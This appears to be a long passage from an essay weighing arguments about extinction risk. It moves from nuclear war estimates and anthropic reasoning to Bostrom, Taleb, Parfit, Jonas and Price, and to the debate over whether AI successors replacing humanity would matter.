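In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled a different path to nuclear war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. They combined data on alarms with assumptions about how leaders would respond. Their estimates of the yearly risk varied by a factor of more than 100, and the highest were several percent.

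A 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute instead surveyed experts and forecasters. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while forecasters with good track records on other questions gave 1%. Spread evenly over two decades, that is about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. These figures aren't directly comparable with Hellman's, since a war could kill 10 million people without becoming an all-out exchange. Taken together, the studies make both 0.1% and 1% a year defensible, and any more precise estimate needs justification.

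Most of the deaths in a nuclear war might come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and shorten growing seasons. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the effect on crops, livestock and fisheries. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia kills about 360 million people directly, and hunger kills more than 5 billion by the end of the second year. A large war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion.

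Those totals depend on how much soot rises and on what survivors do. The worst case assumes 150 million tonnes of soot, and a group at Los Alamos found in 2018 that the fires of a smaller regional war might send up far less than others had calculated. Xia's team also assumed that international trade in food stops. People would probably adapt in ways the model leaves out, though they would have to do so while governments and transport were collapsing. Even in the worst case, billions of people survive the first two years, so on these numbers nuclear war would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

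### Did the weapons prevent larger wars?

The defence of nuclear weapons is that they prevented war between great powers by making it suicidal. Quillette's 2026 essay *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* makes this case strongly. Major wars killed tens of millions of people between Napoleon's time and 1945, but none has broken out between great powers since. Over the same period, the world's population grew by about 6 billion and its yearly output by 162 trillion dollars. The essay puts the death toll of a third world war without nuclear weapons at more than 90 million, and concludes that abolishing the weapons would be a catastrophe.

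Fear of nuclear war surely restrained leaders in 1962 and at other moments, but it is much less clear how much of the long peace that fear explains. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War and the victors' satisfaction with what they had gained would have kept the peace anyway. The growth in population and output also owes much to vaccines, fertilizer and better crops, which did not depend on the bomb.

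The peace since 1945 is still too short to show statistically whether nuclear weapons prevent large wars. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states since 1823 and found in 2018 that long quiet periods are normal in the data. By his estimate, the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out from the earlier pattern. Countries have attacked nuclear powers, as Argentina did when it invaded the British Falkland Islands in 1982, and India and Pakistan fought a war in 1999 when both had nuclear weapons. But these wars stayed small, so they fit the claim that the weapons prevent large ones.

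Suppose the defenders are right, and that without nuclear weapons a world war would kill 90 million people every 50 years. The weapons then save an average of 1.8 million lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion, the expected loss exceeds this saving once the yearly risk passes

1.8 million ÷ 5 billion = 0.036%.

If the soot estimates are much too high and a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, the break-even risk is 0.36%. Hellman's range extends from below the earlier break-even figure to above this one. So even if the weapons kept the peace, the risk may have been well worth taking or far too high.

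The essay also conflates the decision to build nuclear weapons with the decision to keep them. Once several hostile countries have nuclear weapons, giving them up may be dangerous, and a person can hold that view while wishing that nobody had built them. Only the decision to build them is a precedent for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The essay also makes only a modest claim for the success of the standoff, which it describes as a way to postpone a "potentially terminal conflict" for as long as possible.

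### What 81 years can show

If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years is one minus the yearly risk, raised to the 81st power.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8.5% |

The usual way to weigh such evidence is to compare how likely it is under each hypothesis. The peaceful record is 0.92 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 2.1 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, roughly as strong as the evidence that a coin has two heads after one toss lands heads. The record favours 0.1% over 3% by about eleven to one. At the conventional 95% confidence level, it excludes only yearly risks above about 3.6%.

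Someone who considered the three risks in the table equally likely in 1945 should, by 2026, give 64% to the lowest, 31% to the middle one and 6% to the highest. The chance of a nuclear war in the next 81 years would then be about 27%. Survival has improved the outlook a good deal, but few people would accept the remaining risk if it were first proposed today. It would take about 330 years without a nuclear war to favour an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by twenty to one.

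The risk varied from year to year. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the missile crisis at "between one out of three and even". If it was one in three, and every other year had been safe, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would still have been 67%. The record therefore limits how high the total risk since 1945 is likely to have been, but it is little help in estimating the risk in any one year, including next year.

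### Survivorship bias and the anthropic shadow

All this takes survival at face value. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a risk only from the cases that lasted long enough to be counted. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found ten living centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, the evidence would be excellent. The argument from gratitude has the same weakness as the study of centenarians.

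Human extinction would leave nobody to observe it, so people can only observe histories in which it didn't happen. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this observation selection effect makes people systematically underestimate the likelihood of catastrophes incompatible with the existence of observers. Its examples are asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose rates scientists estimate from past events.

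In their model, each period has some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has some chance of surviving each eruption. Suppose the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period and the chance that life survives it is 1 in 10. Histories with many eruptions mostly end in extinction, so the ones that still contain observers have unusually few. Survivors would typically find eruptions in only 1 of every 11 past periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

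Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation gives what survivors would see for a given true rate, whereas a scientist has to infer the rate from the record. Survival is evidence against a high rate, because life would hardly ever last long if eruptions were that frequent.

To illustrate his point, suppose that life has survived 11 periods and geologists find traces of exactly one eruption. The table compares true eruption rates of 1 in 2 and 1 in 11, still assuming a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption.

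| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to one |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to one |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to one |

The anthropic shadow appears in the second row, where the geological record points to a higher rate than the observed one. The effect in the first row outweighs it, and over a long record the two combine so that the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

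A defender of the anthropic shadow might answer that survival can't count as evidence, since nobody could have observed anything else. Thomas responds by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen life on Earth end, so she can treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same facts about the Earth's history has the same evidence, so the two should reach the same estimate. Whether someone could have had different evidence does not change the weight of the evidence they have.

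The weakest step in the argument rests on a disputed view of how to reason when the number of people who will ever live depends on the chance being estimated. Some philosophers apply the known chances to an imaginary person who does not yet know which human being they are. When this person learns who they are, they come to think worlds with fewer people more likely, and so early extinction more likely. Thomas instead applies the known chances to people in their ordinary situation. He admits that this is disputable, but it seems the better choice, because on the other view even the odds of a coin toss could depend on how many people the toss would later cause to exist.

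The gap can also be small in practice. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to estimate the rate of cosmic disasters that would sterilize a whole region of space. They relied on the Earth's late formation rather than its survival, reasoning that if such disasters were common, observers would more probably find themselves on an older planet. They concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas gets 4.5 billion years from survival alone, which is close agreement for a question this speculative.

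The anthropic shadow applies poorly to nuclear war, because even in Xia's worst case some people would survive to know that it had happened. If the yearly risk since 1945 had been 10%, there would very probably have been a war, and most possible observers would be living in its aftermath. The problem with citing the peaceful record is simply that 81 years is a short time.

### Why near misses still count

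Near misses provide evidence that survival alone does not, because observers exist whether or not an alarm sounds. In Thomas's model, eruptions that life survived are near misses, and a geologist can count them to estimate the rate of eruptions. Historians can likewise count crises and false alarms, but to estimate the risk of war they also need the chance that each would have led to one. Unlike the geologist in the model, they don't know that chance.

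Survival provides some evidence about that second number. Suppose there have been ten serious incidents. If each had a 30% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would have had only about a 3% chance of avoiding war in all ten. At 10% each, that chance rises to 35%, and at 1% it rises to 90%. The record therefore counts heavily against a risk as high as 30% per incident, but it is compatible with anything from 1% to 10%.

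Safeguards did keep some of these incidents from escalating, and a system that still has several independent checks after one fails deserves credit for that. But taking every incident as proof that the safeguards worked repeats the reasoning of NASA's managers about the eroded seals on the shuttle. How reassuring an incident is depends on what stopped it. Engineers can test a second radar that correctly shows an empty sky, but an officer's hunch is harder to rely on next time.

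Partial disasters can be similarly useful. Asteroid researchers use the distribution of crater sizes to help estimate how often large bodies strike, without having to observe a strike that causes human extinction. The Castle Bravo test exposed an error in bomb design and killed one man on a fishing boat. If a technology can fail on a small scale first, its early accidents will give warning of larger ones. A record without accidents is less reassuring when the first serious failure might kill everyone.

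### Failed predictions and the base rate of extinction

Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, applies the track-record argument to people who forecast catastrophe. In 1963 Bertrand Russell put the odds at "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century because of nuclear war. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution forecast that three-quarters of animal species would be extinct before 2000. In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell expected oil production to peak around 2022, and war, starvation and possibly extinction to follow. Bailey concludes that people should be skeptical of new warnings of this kind.

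Russell's forecast is precise enough to score. Odds of three to one against surviving 37 years imply a yearly risk of about 3.7%. If he was right, humanity had a one in four chance of reaching 2000 and about a 9% chance of reaching 2026. Survival therefore counts against his forecast by roughly ten to one compared with a forecast of almost no danger, but it is only weak evidence against a forecast of 0.5% a year. Russell gave his odds the year after the missile crisis, and the superpowers soon installed a hotline and signed a treaty limiting tests. A warning can look foolish afterwards because it persuaded people to act, though forecasters too easily use this as an excuse.

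Bailey's list also has a selection problem. Nobody would be left to write about a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on record is either false or still open, whatever the true risk. This problem doesn't apply to Ehrlich's and Ripley's forecasts, because billions of people could have lived to see them come true. Those forecasts are therefore better evidence than Russell's that experts exaggerate.

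Bailey picked his four examples because the warnings failed, so they can't show how often such warnings fail. Reassuring forecasts go wrong too. In 1949 the advisers thought it by no means certain that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but it tested a full-scale one in six. A fair test would include both kinds of forecast, chosen before anyone knew the results. Without one, Bailey has a decent reason to discount a warning that rests only on the forecaster's reputation, but much less reason to discount one backed by an argument that others can check.

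A related claim is that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of a new threat should start from zero. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which is strong evidence about natural dangers. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall compared a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million with one of about 1 in 14,000. Survival for 200,000 years favours the lower figure by about a million to one. They worried that observation selection might undermine this inference, but it doesn't if Thomas is right.

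Almost none of those years had nuclear weapons in them, so we can't use them to judge the danger from nuclear weapons. The relevant record is 81 years long, and the absence of a nuclear war in that time doesn't show that the risk is zero. A simple rule that goes back to Laplace adds one imaginary year with a nuclear war and one without to the count, which gives 1 in 83, or about 1.2% a year. The rule assumes at the start that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so the result is probably too high, but it shows how little a short clean record can prove. If we instead started with a probability of exactly zero, no amount of evidence could raise it under the rules of probability.

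### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reads the same history the opposite way. He pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn of possible inventions. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed, and a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls so far, none of them black. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, because people cannot put a ball back and have seldom tried to see its colour before drawing it.

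Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large factories to make, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion at home by running a current through metal between panes of glass. Among millions of people with the means, a few would want to destroy a city, and civilization would be unlikely to last. Real bombs are hard to make because of how the physics happened to turn out, not because of any decision by Szilard or Truman.

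Bostrom hypothesizes that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless societies become far better at policing individuals and acting together across borders. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He discusses very intrusive surveillance as one possible safeguard, and accepts that it would create its own dangers.

The record of past draws fits urns with very different shares of black balls. As with the 100 people who ate the new mushroom, 100 inventions without a black ball still leave room for a share of up to 3%. At 3%, the chance of at least one black ball in the next 50 draws is 78%. At 0.1%, it is 5%. So neither the urn analogy nor the clean record shows whether disaster is likely. Bostrom has to justify the fear with particular cases, such as cheap biological weapons, which is what Hanson demands of anyone who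 wants to block a new technology.

One reply is that the draws aren't independent. David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that civilizations perish because they do not know enough to solve their problems. In the urn analogy, a vaccine drawn today can turn tomorrow's black ball grey, and a society that stops drawing also stops finding defences. The analogy does overlook this, but an invention can also make an older one more dangerous. The order of inventions matters too, because a defence that arrives ten years after the weapon may be too late to save anyone.

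Hanson objected to the remedy because a world government strong enough to stop every individual from using a black ball could also ruin everyone through a single bad decision, and there would be no rival governments to survive the mistake. David Manheim made a different criticism in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), arguing that modern societies might collapse even without a black ball because their systems are growing more complex and interdependent.

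None of these replies shows that we can expect to survive the next dangerous technology because we have survived nuclear weapons. We survived them partly because bomb material is hard to make, a difficulty that comes from the properties of uranium and plutonium. Anyone who claims that the next dangerous technology will turn out the same way has to show that a comparable obstacle, or something else, would prevent a few reckless people from using it.

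## Whether the size of the possible loss changes the comparison

Suppose 10,000 people cross an ocean in 100 ships, and each ship has an independent 20% risk of sinking with everyone aboard. On average, 20 ships sink and 2,000 people drown. If all 10,000 people instead sail in one ship with the same 20% risk, the expected loss is still 2,000 deaths, and each passenger still has a 1 in 5 chance of drowning. But the chance that nobody arrives rises from 0.2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁷⁰, to 1 in 5.

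The fleet's losses are also much easier to predict. It would lose between 10 and 30 ships about 99 times in 100, so its organisers could plan for that, and later crews could learn from the wrecks. These advantages disappear if the ships share a danger. If there is a 1% chance that a hurricane sinks the whole fleet, the chance of losing everyone is at least 1%, however many ships sail.

The voyages to Sahul and Polynesia did not put all of humanity at risk, because a lost raft or a failed settlement left people alive on other islands. Even the conquest of the Americas, one of the largest losses of life in history, did not endanger the whole species. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) dates the arrival of that danger to the 20th century. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten the species, and by 1960 they plausibly could.

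Repetition makes a shared risk worse. A civilization that takes ten separate 5% risks of extinction has about a 60% chance of surviving all ten (0.95¹⁰). If it takes fifty, the chance is below 8%. Each risk may look tolerable to the people deciding about it, especially if they cite the earlier ones as precedents.

### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors built a version of the precautionary principle on this arithmetic. Versions of the principle hold that serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve theirs for ruin, meaning a loss from which the system cannot recover, such as a species going extinct or a gambler losing all the money he could bet. For harm that stays local, they accept ordinary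 weighing of costs and benefits.

Their central claim is that a risk of ruin is never a one-off, because if taking it once is reasonable, taking it again is reasonable for the same reason. As the risk is repeated, the total chance of ruin approaches 100%. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 7,000 exposures and 99% likely after about 46,000. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

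That conclusion is too strong, because the total risk approaches 100% only if the later risks stay large enough. Suppose the first risk is 5%, the next is 2.5%, and each later risk is half the one before. The chance of surviving the endless series is about 90%. So the calculation supports requiring risks to shrink quickly, which is easier than avoiding them entirely.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it is permanent, and that no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But if the loss is infinite, a 1 in 2 chance of ruin and a 1 in a trillion chance have the same infinite expected loss, so the method gives no reason to prefer the second. Halting a technology might also carry some chance of ruin, for example if the technology would have helped to deflect an asteroid, and then both options would have an infinite expected loss.

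They avoid paralysis by treating some risks as practically zero, such as the natural variations that the Earth has survived for 3 billion years. That is sensible, but somebody has to judge which risks are real before applying the rule. They judged that genetically modified crops posed a risk of global harm and called for severe limits on them, but considered the dangers of nuclear energy more local. Someone who disagrees with them about the crops could accept their whole argument about ruin and still support planting the crops.

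Their discussion of connected systems holds up better. No single accident dominates the total damage when local accidents are independent, but when systems depend on each other, one failure can account for most of it, as in a pandemic or the financial crash of 2008. Calm years before the crash had made the financial system look safer than it was. We can therefore learn little from a long record of separate accidents about the risk of a technology that could make them happen together.

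### Parfit's two wars

Nothing so far explains why losing everyone should be worse than the number of deaths alone implies. If only the number of deaths matters, the fleet and the single ship are equally bad. Derek Parfit gave the best-known answer at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more.

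Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war, which leaves some survivors, than between the first war and the second, which kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilization is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years. The second war would prevent nearly all of human history, because most of it has yet to happen.

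Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted to prevent extinction but did not generally consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left a few survivors. More of them did when asked about an animal species or prompted to think about long-term consequences. This suggests that people usually answer as they do partly because they focus on the immediate deaths, although a prompt can also steer people towards an answer.

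If Parfit is right that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99 percent of people, the precedents don't include the most important kind of loss. Explorers and settlers risked their own lives, and sometimes the lives of entire peoples, but they did not risk human extinction. People can therefore be glad of every past ocean crossing without having accepted a risk of that kind.

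### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives a practical reason for treating such losses separately. He sorts risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or everyone) and by whether the victims can recover. He argues that our habits for dealing with danger come from long experience of poisonous foods, epidemics, earthquakes and wars. Survivors learned from each of those disasters, but no one can learn from a first disaster that leaves no survivors.

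Learning from accidents has worked well in aviation. After three De Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, broke up in the air, the manufacturer strengthened the cabin. According to Nielsen, deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in the last 50 years. The accidents that killed early passengers provided knowledge that made later flights safer. This method isn't available for a technology whose first serious accident kills everyone, because nobody would survive to use the knowledge.

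Bostrom's point does not cover dangers that first show up in smaller accidents, such as Castle Bravo. A defender of going ahead could fairly say that we should continue while the accidents are small. But this works only if the accidents resemble the catastrophe and people can stop after an accident.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, also objects to Bostrom's categories on moral grounds. It argues that he sets the bar for an existential risk unnecessarily high, so that historical violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser class. Bostrom writes that even the worst disasters so far have been "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole, which is a cold description of events that include the Second World War. He adds that a risk is not acceptable just because it is endurable. His category of existential risk helps in asking whether anyone could correct a mistake,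 but it is a poor guide to how much people suffered.

An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction, so a worldwide ban that kept everyone poor forever could be one. Someone who opposes a dangerous technology on Bostrom's grounds therefore has a reason to prefer a moratorium that can end to a permanent ban.

### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas objected to gambling with humanity without relying on a calculation of the loss. He argued in *Technology and Responsibility* that modern technology had created moral questions with "no precedent" in traditional ethics. In his later book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he rewrote Kant's rule about acting on principles that everyone could follow. According to the summary in The Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), his version was that people should act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence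 of genuine human life".

Jonas concluded from this that nobody may gamble with the existence or essential character of humanity. In his view, a person may risk his own life and perhaps even has a right to end it, but humanity as a whole has no right to suicide, and no leader can claim one on its behalf. He held that the duty to ensure humanity's continued existence is unconditional, so even the consent of everyone alive would not cancel it.

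He did allow a leader to risk a great deal to escape a supreme evil, but not to make an improvement, because people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil. This distinction fits the historical cases quite well. The Manhattan Project began as a response to the fear of a Nazi bomb, while someone who wants to risk extinction for faster growth is seeking a gain that people could live without. The distinction is less clear when the promised gain is itself a rescue, such as a cure for a disease that is already killing millions.

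Taken literally, the rule forbids almost every large policy, since hardly any has exactly zero chance of contributing to extinction. It also doesn't help people choose when every option puts humanity at risk. Jonas replied that when the stakes are this high and knowledge is poor, people should give more weight to predictions of doom than to predictions of bliss. That makes the rule workable as a burden of proof, but to work as a prohibition it still needs a threshold, which Jonas did not supply.

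### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes the more modest proposal that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He objects that the editors dismissed this possibility without being nearly certain that it wouldn't happen, though he does not claim that it is likely.

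He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas of institutions that arrange their procedures to avoid the worse kind of mistake. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be fine because it tries hard not to send home anyone having a heart attack. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Price suggests 1 in 10 million as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk from technology that could end the species. He bases this on aviation, where about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year give roughly one accident per 10 million flights. For 8 billion people, a risk at that bound still means 800 expected deaths, and the bound is far looser than the limit Kent proposed for colliders.

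The low bar is a good rule for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't settle what to halt. An emergency room can tolerate false alarms only when checking a patient does little harm. If keeping a healthy patient overnight did as much harm as a heart attack, the hospital would need better evidence before admitting anyone. So Price's principle supports funding research into an unlikely catastrophe on much weaker evidence than a moratorium would need, and how much evidence a moratorium needs depends on how much would be lost by imposing it.

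### Worlds that ended before

Matthew Barnett, who compared a pause on AI to a pause on electricity, grants that human extinction would be new but argues that technology has always destroyed what people took to be the world. In his view, a band of hunter-gatherers would rightly have seen the coming of agriculture as an existential threat. Farming societies brought large-scale war, slavery and population replacement, and whole cultures disappeared. People then had little idea of a shared humanity, so the end of their own culture was the end of everything that mattered to them.

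Barnett continues that, from a wider point of view, the world went on because humanity was larger than any one tribe. He thinks we now repeat the tribe's mistake by treating the human species as the whole world. In his view, advanced AI systems may be a new kind of people, and most future friendships, discoveries and acts of kindness may take place among them. He expects peaceful coexistence and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent. But he thinks the result would matter for the AIs too, and he is happy to trade the world he knows for progress, as he is glad his ancestors did.

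This is a serious challenge to anyone who values humanity only because it is their own group. It also shows that it is careless to claim past generations never faced a total loss. Bostrom himself counts the destruction of several American Indian nations as terminal disasters for those peoples, though humanity survived.

But the hunter-gatherers are a strange precedent for going ahead. If farming destroyed everything they cared about, without their consent, then they had good reason to resist it, and the later success of other people's descendants does not show otherwise. Barnett must also claim that the gains to those who came later justified the destruction of those who were there. Some people will accept that, but it is much harder to defend than the claim that our ancestors were brave.

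Farming also spread over thousands of years, began independently in several regions, and left other people alive who could love, suffer and learn much as the vanished bands had. We don't yet know whether AI successors would have any experiences. If they didn't, there would be no experience to value from the wider point of view either. The argument also covers only a catastrophe that leaves successors, and an engineered plague or a nuclear war that killed everyone would leave none.

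In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson defines "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of one's descendants, which for humans is now mostly culture. He argues that because people are training AI systems on human laws, art, jokes and ideals, these systems will carry our genes and count as our descendants. He compares fear of them to a proposal to ban people from leaving Earth on the grounds that those living in space would eventually outnumber those on the ground and might attack them. Since no space people exist yet, he says, it makes no sense to take sides against one group of one's own descendants.

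Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, adds that the usual case for AI doom would also apply to our own descendants. He was reviewing a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training an AI reveals little about what it will want once it is powerful. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans without making their later tastes, such as the one for artificial sweeteners, predictable. Hanson replies that selection and training will change human descendants too, so if unpredictable change is enough to make a powerful successor deadly and its life worthless, we should fear our great-great-grandchildren. Some people told him that AI differs because it would change faster, but he does not see why the amount of change per year should matter, and he expects human culture to change quickly too.

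Speed seems to matter for a practical reason. When values change slowly, older people can object, teach, bargain and keep some legal power, and each generation is only a little more powerful than the last. Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, himself observed that faster change creates more scope for conflict, because people live to see younger generations with more power and values they dislike. A rapid transfer of power to AI would be an extreme case of this.

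The best reply to the appeal to descendants comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* He agrees that people have a long history of mistaking difference for danger, but says some differences, such as a willingness to murder, deserve fear. He thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will share human values from the fact that companies train them to fit into the human economy. Laws that now deter violence might also stop working if AIs held most of the physical power.

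Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad of the process that gave it its values. If people created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would be glad that nobody had stopped us, but their gladness would not show that we had chosen well. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of how we live after hearing our reasons. Perhaps Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong. Hanson can't rely on such agreement, because he believes values change mainly through causes other than better reasoning.

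The same point applies to Barnett's gladness about his ancestors. Carlsmith concedes that Hanson has found something uncomfortable. If human values would drift into something horrible even without AI, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control their grandchildren, which most people would rather not do.

Hanson also argues in his essays that neither long-term trends nor theory gave any reason to expect AIs that could or would kill everyone soon. Whether or not it is right, this argument concerns the probability of the loss rather than its size. If the probability is very low, his readers need not decide how much they would value a world inhabited only by machines.

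### When tiny probabilities take over

A large enough possible loss can dominate every decision, however unlikely it is. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might live if civilization spread through space. He calculated that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in that expansion to lower existential risk by one percentage point. The interests of people now alive carry very little weight in this calculation.

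Bostrom also described a mugger who forgot his weapon, so he asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay you tomorrow with an enormous number of happy days. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion. He raises his offer until the chance multiplied by the reward exceeds the value of the wallet, and anyone who strictly maximizes expected value has to hand it over. Critics say the case for halting a technology because of a tiny chance of extinction has the same structure.

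Taleb's arithmetic is a problem for the obvious defence of ignoring any probability below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. A company that wanted approval for a risk of 1 in 1,000 could split its project into 10,000 steps, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million. Every step would fall below the threshold, but the total risk would still be about 1 in 1,000.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2021) shows that every alternative has a consequence that is hard to accept. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of good life. She can exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a 99.9% chance, then for one that gives a hundred years with 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each exchange looks clearly good. After 50,000 exchanges the prize is an unimaginably long life, but the chance of getting it is below 1 in 10²¹,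 so she will almost certainly die at once. She must accept that result, refuse one of the exchanges, or give up the assumption that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

So the difficulty affects every theory of decisions under risk, and nobody can dismiss a particular warning merely because the difficulty is unsolved. People can usually refuse the mugger because they have no evidence for his story. Anyone can match a story in which an invention ends the world with one in which abandoning the invention ends it, and without evidence the two roughly cancel out. A warning should outweigh the opposite story when it comes with a mechanism that others can check, as Teller's question about nitrogen did.

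### Doubts about counting future people

Parfit's comparison depends on the value of people who may never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die but does not harm people who would have been born later, because they will never exist. The extra loss in Parfit's second war is then mainly the 80 million additional deaths.

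Strict neutrality has a strange consequence, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. A major policy changes who meets whom and when children are conceived, so after a century or two it changes who exists. If we use up the soil and leave a miserable planet, the people living there could not say we made them worse off, since under another policy they would never have been born. Most people still think we would have done something wrong. This judgment suggests we care about future lives even when we cannot identify anyone we have harmed, but it doesn't follow that each possible life counts as much as a present one.

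There is also a mathematical reason for doubt, even if future people matter. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that if extinction risk is high in every century, the expected future is short. With a 20% risk in each century, humanity can expect to survive 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 more centuries. Removing all of the risk for this century alone would raise that to 5, and the gain would be one century however high the risk per century was. A pessimist about technology therefore can't simply assume that preventing one disaster secures a billion years.

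Thorstad's result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each century after that. Removing this century's risk then adds about 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is in a temporary period of high risk, in which its power has outgrown its wisdom. Nielsen gives a reason to doubt that the danger is temporary. He thinks civilization will have to make itself safe repeatedly as it discovers new ways to cause destruction, and he adds that AI successors would have to worry about their own successors going rogue. If he is right, the danger would continue even if AI replaced humanity.

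Nobody has to resolve these disputes to object to a large risk of extinction. The 8 billion people now alive are enough.

### One in a billion and several percent

The disagreement about future people matters more at some probabilities than at others. The last column of the table uses a figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, with lives of a century each.

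| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million (Price's bound) | 800 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| 5% | 400 million | 500 trillion |

At a risk of 1 in a billion, someone who counts only living people would go ahead with almost any useful technology. Only the last column could support a halt, and it relies on the same combination of a tiny probability and an enormous loss that makes the mugger's offer awkward. If the 1 in a billion figure is trustworthy, it would be reasonable to carry on while asking for more safety research. But a safety argument that might be wrong one time in a thousand seldom justifies such a low figure.

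If the chance of killing everyone is 5%, the expected deaths among people now alive are several times the death toll of the Second World War. Parfit's and Taleb's arguments strengthen the objection to taking such a risk, but the objection holds without them. The fact that people have always taken chances does little to justify the risk, because no voyage or invention described so far is a precedent for knowingly accepting it.

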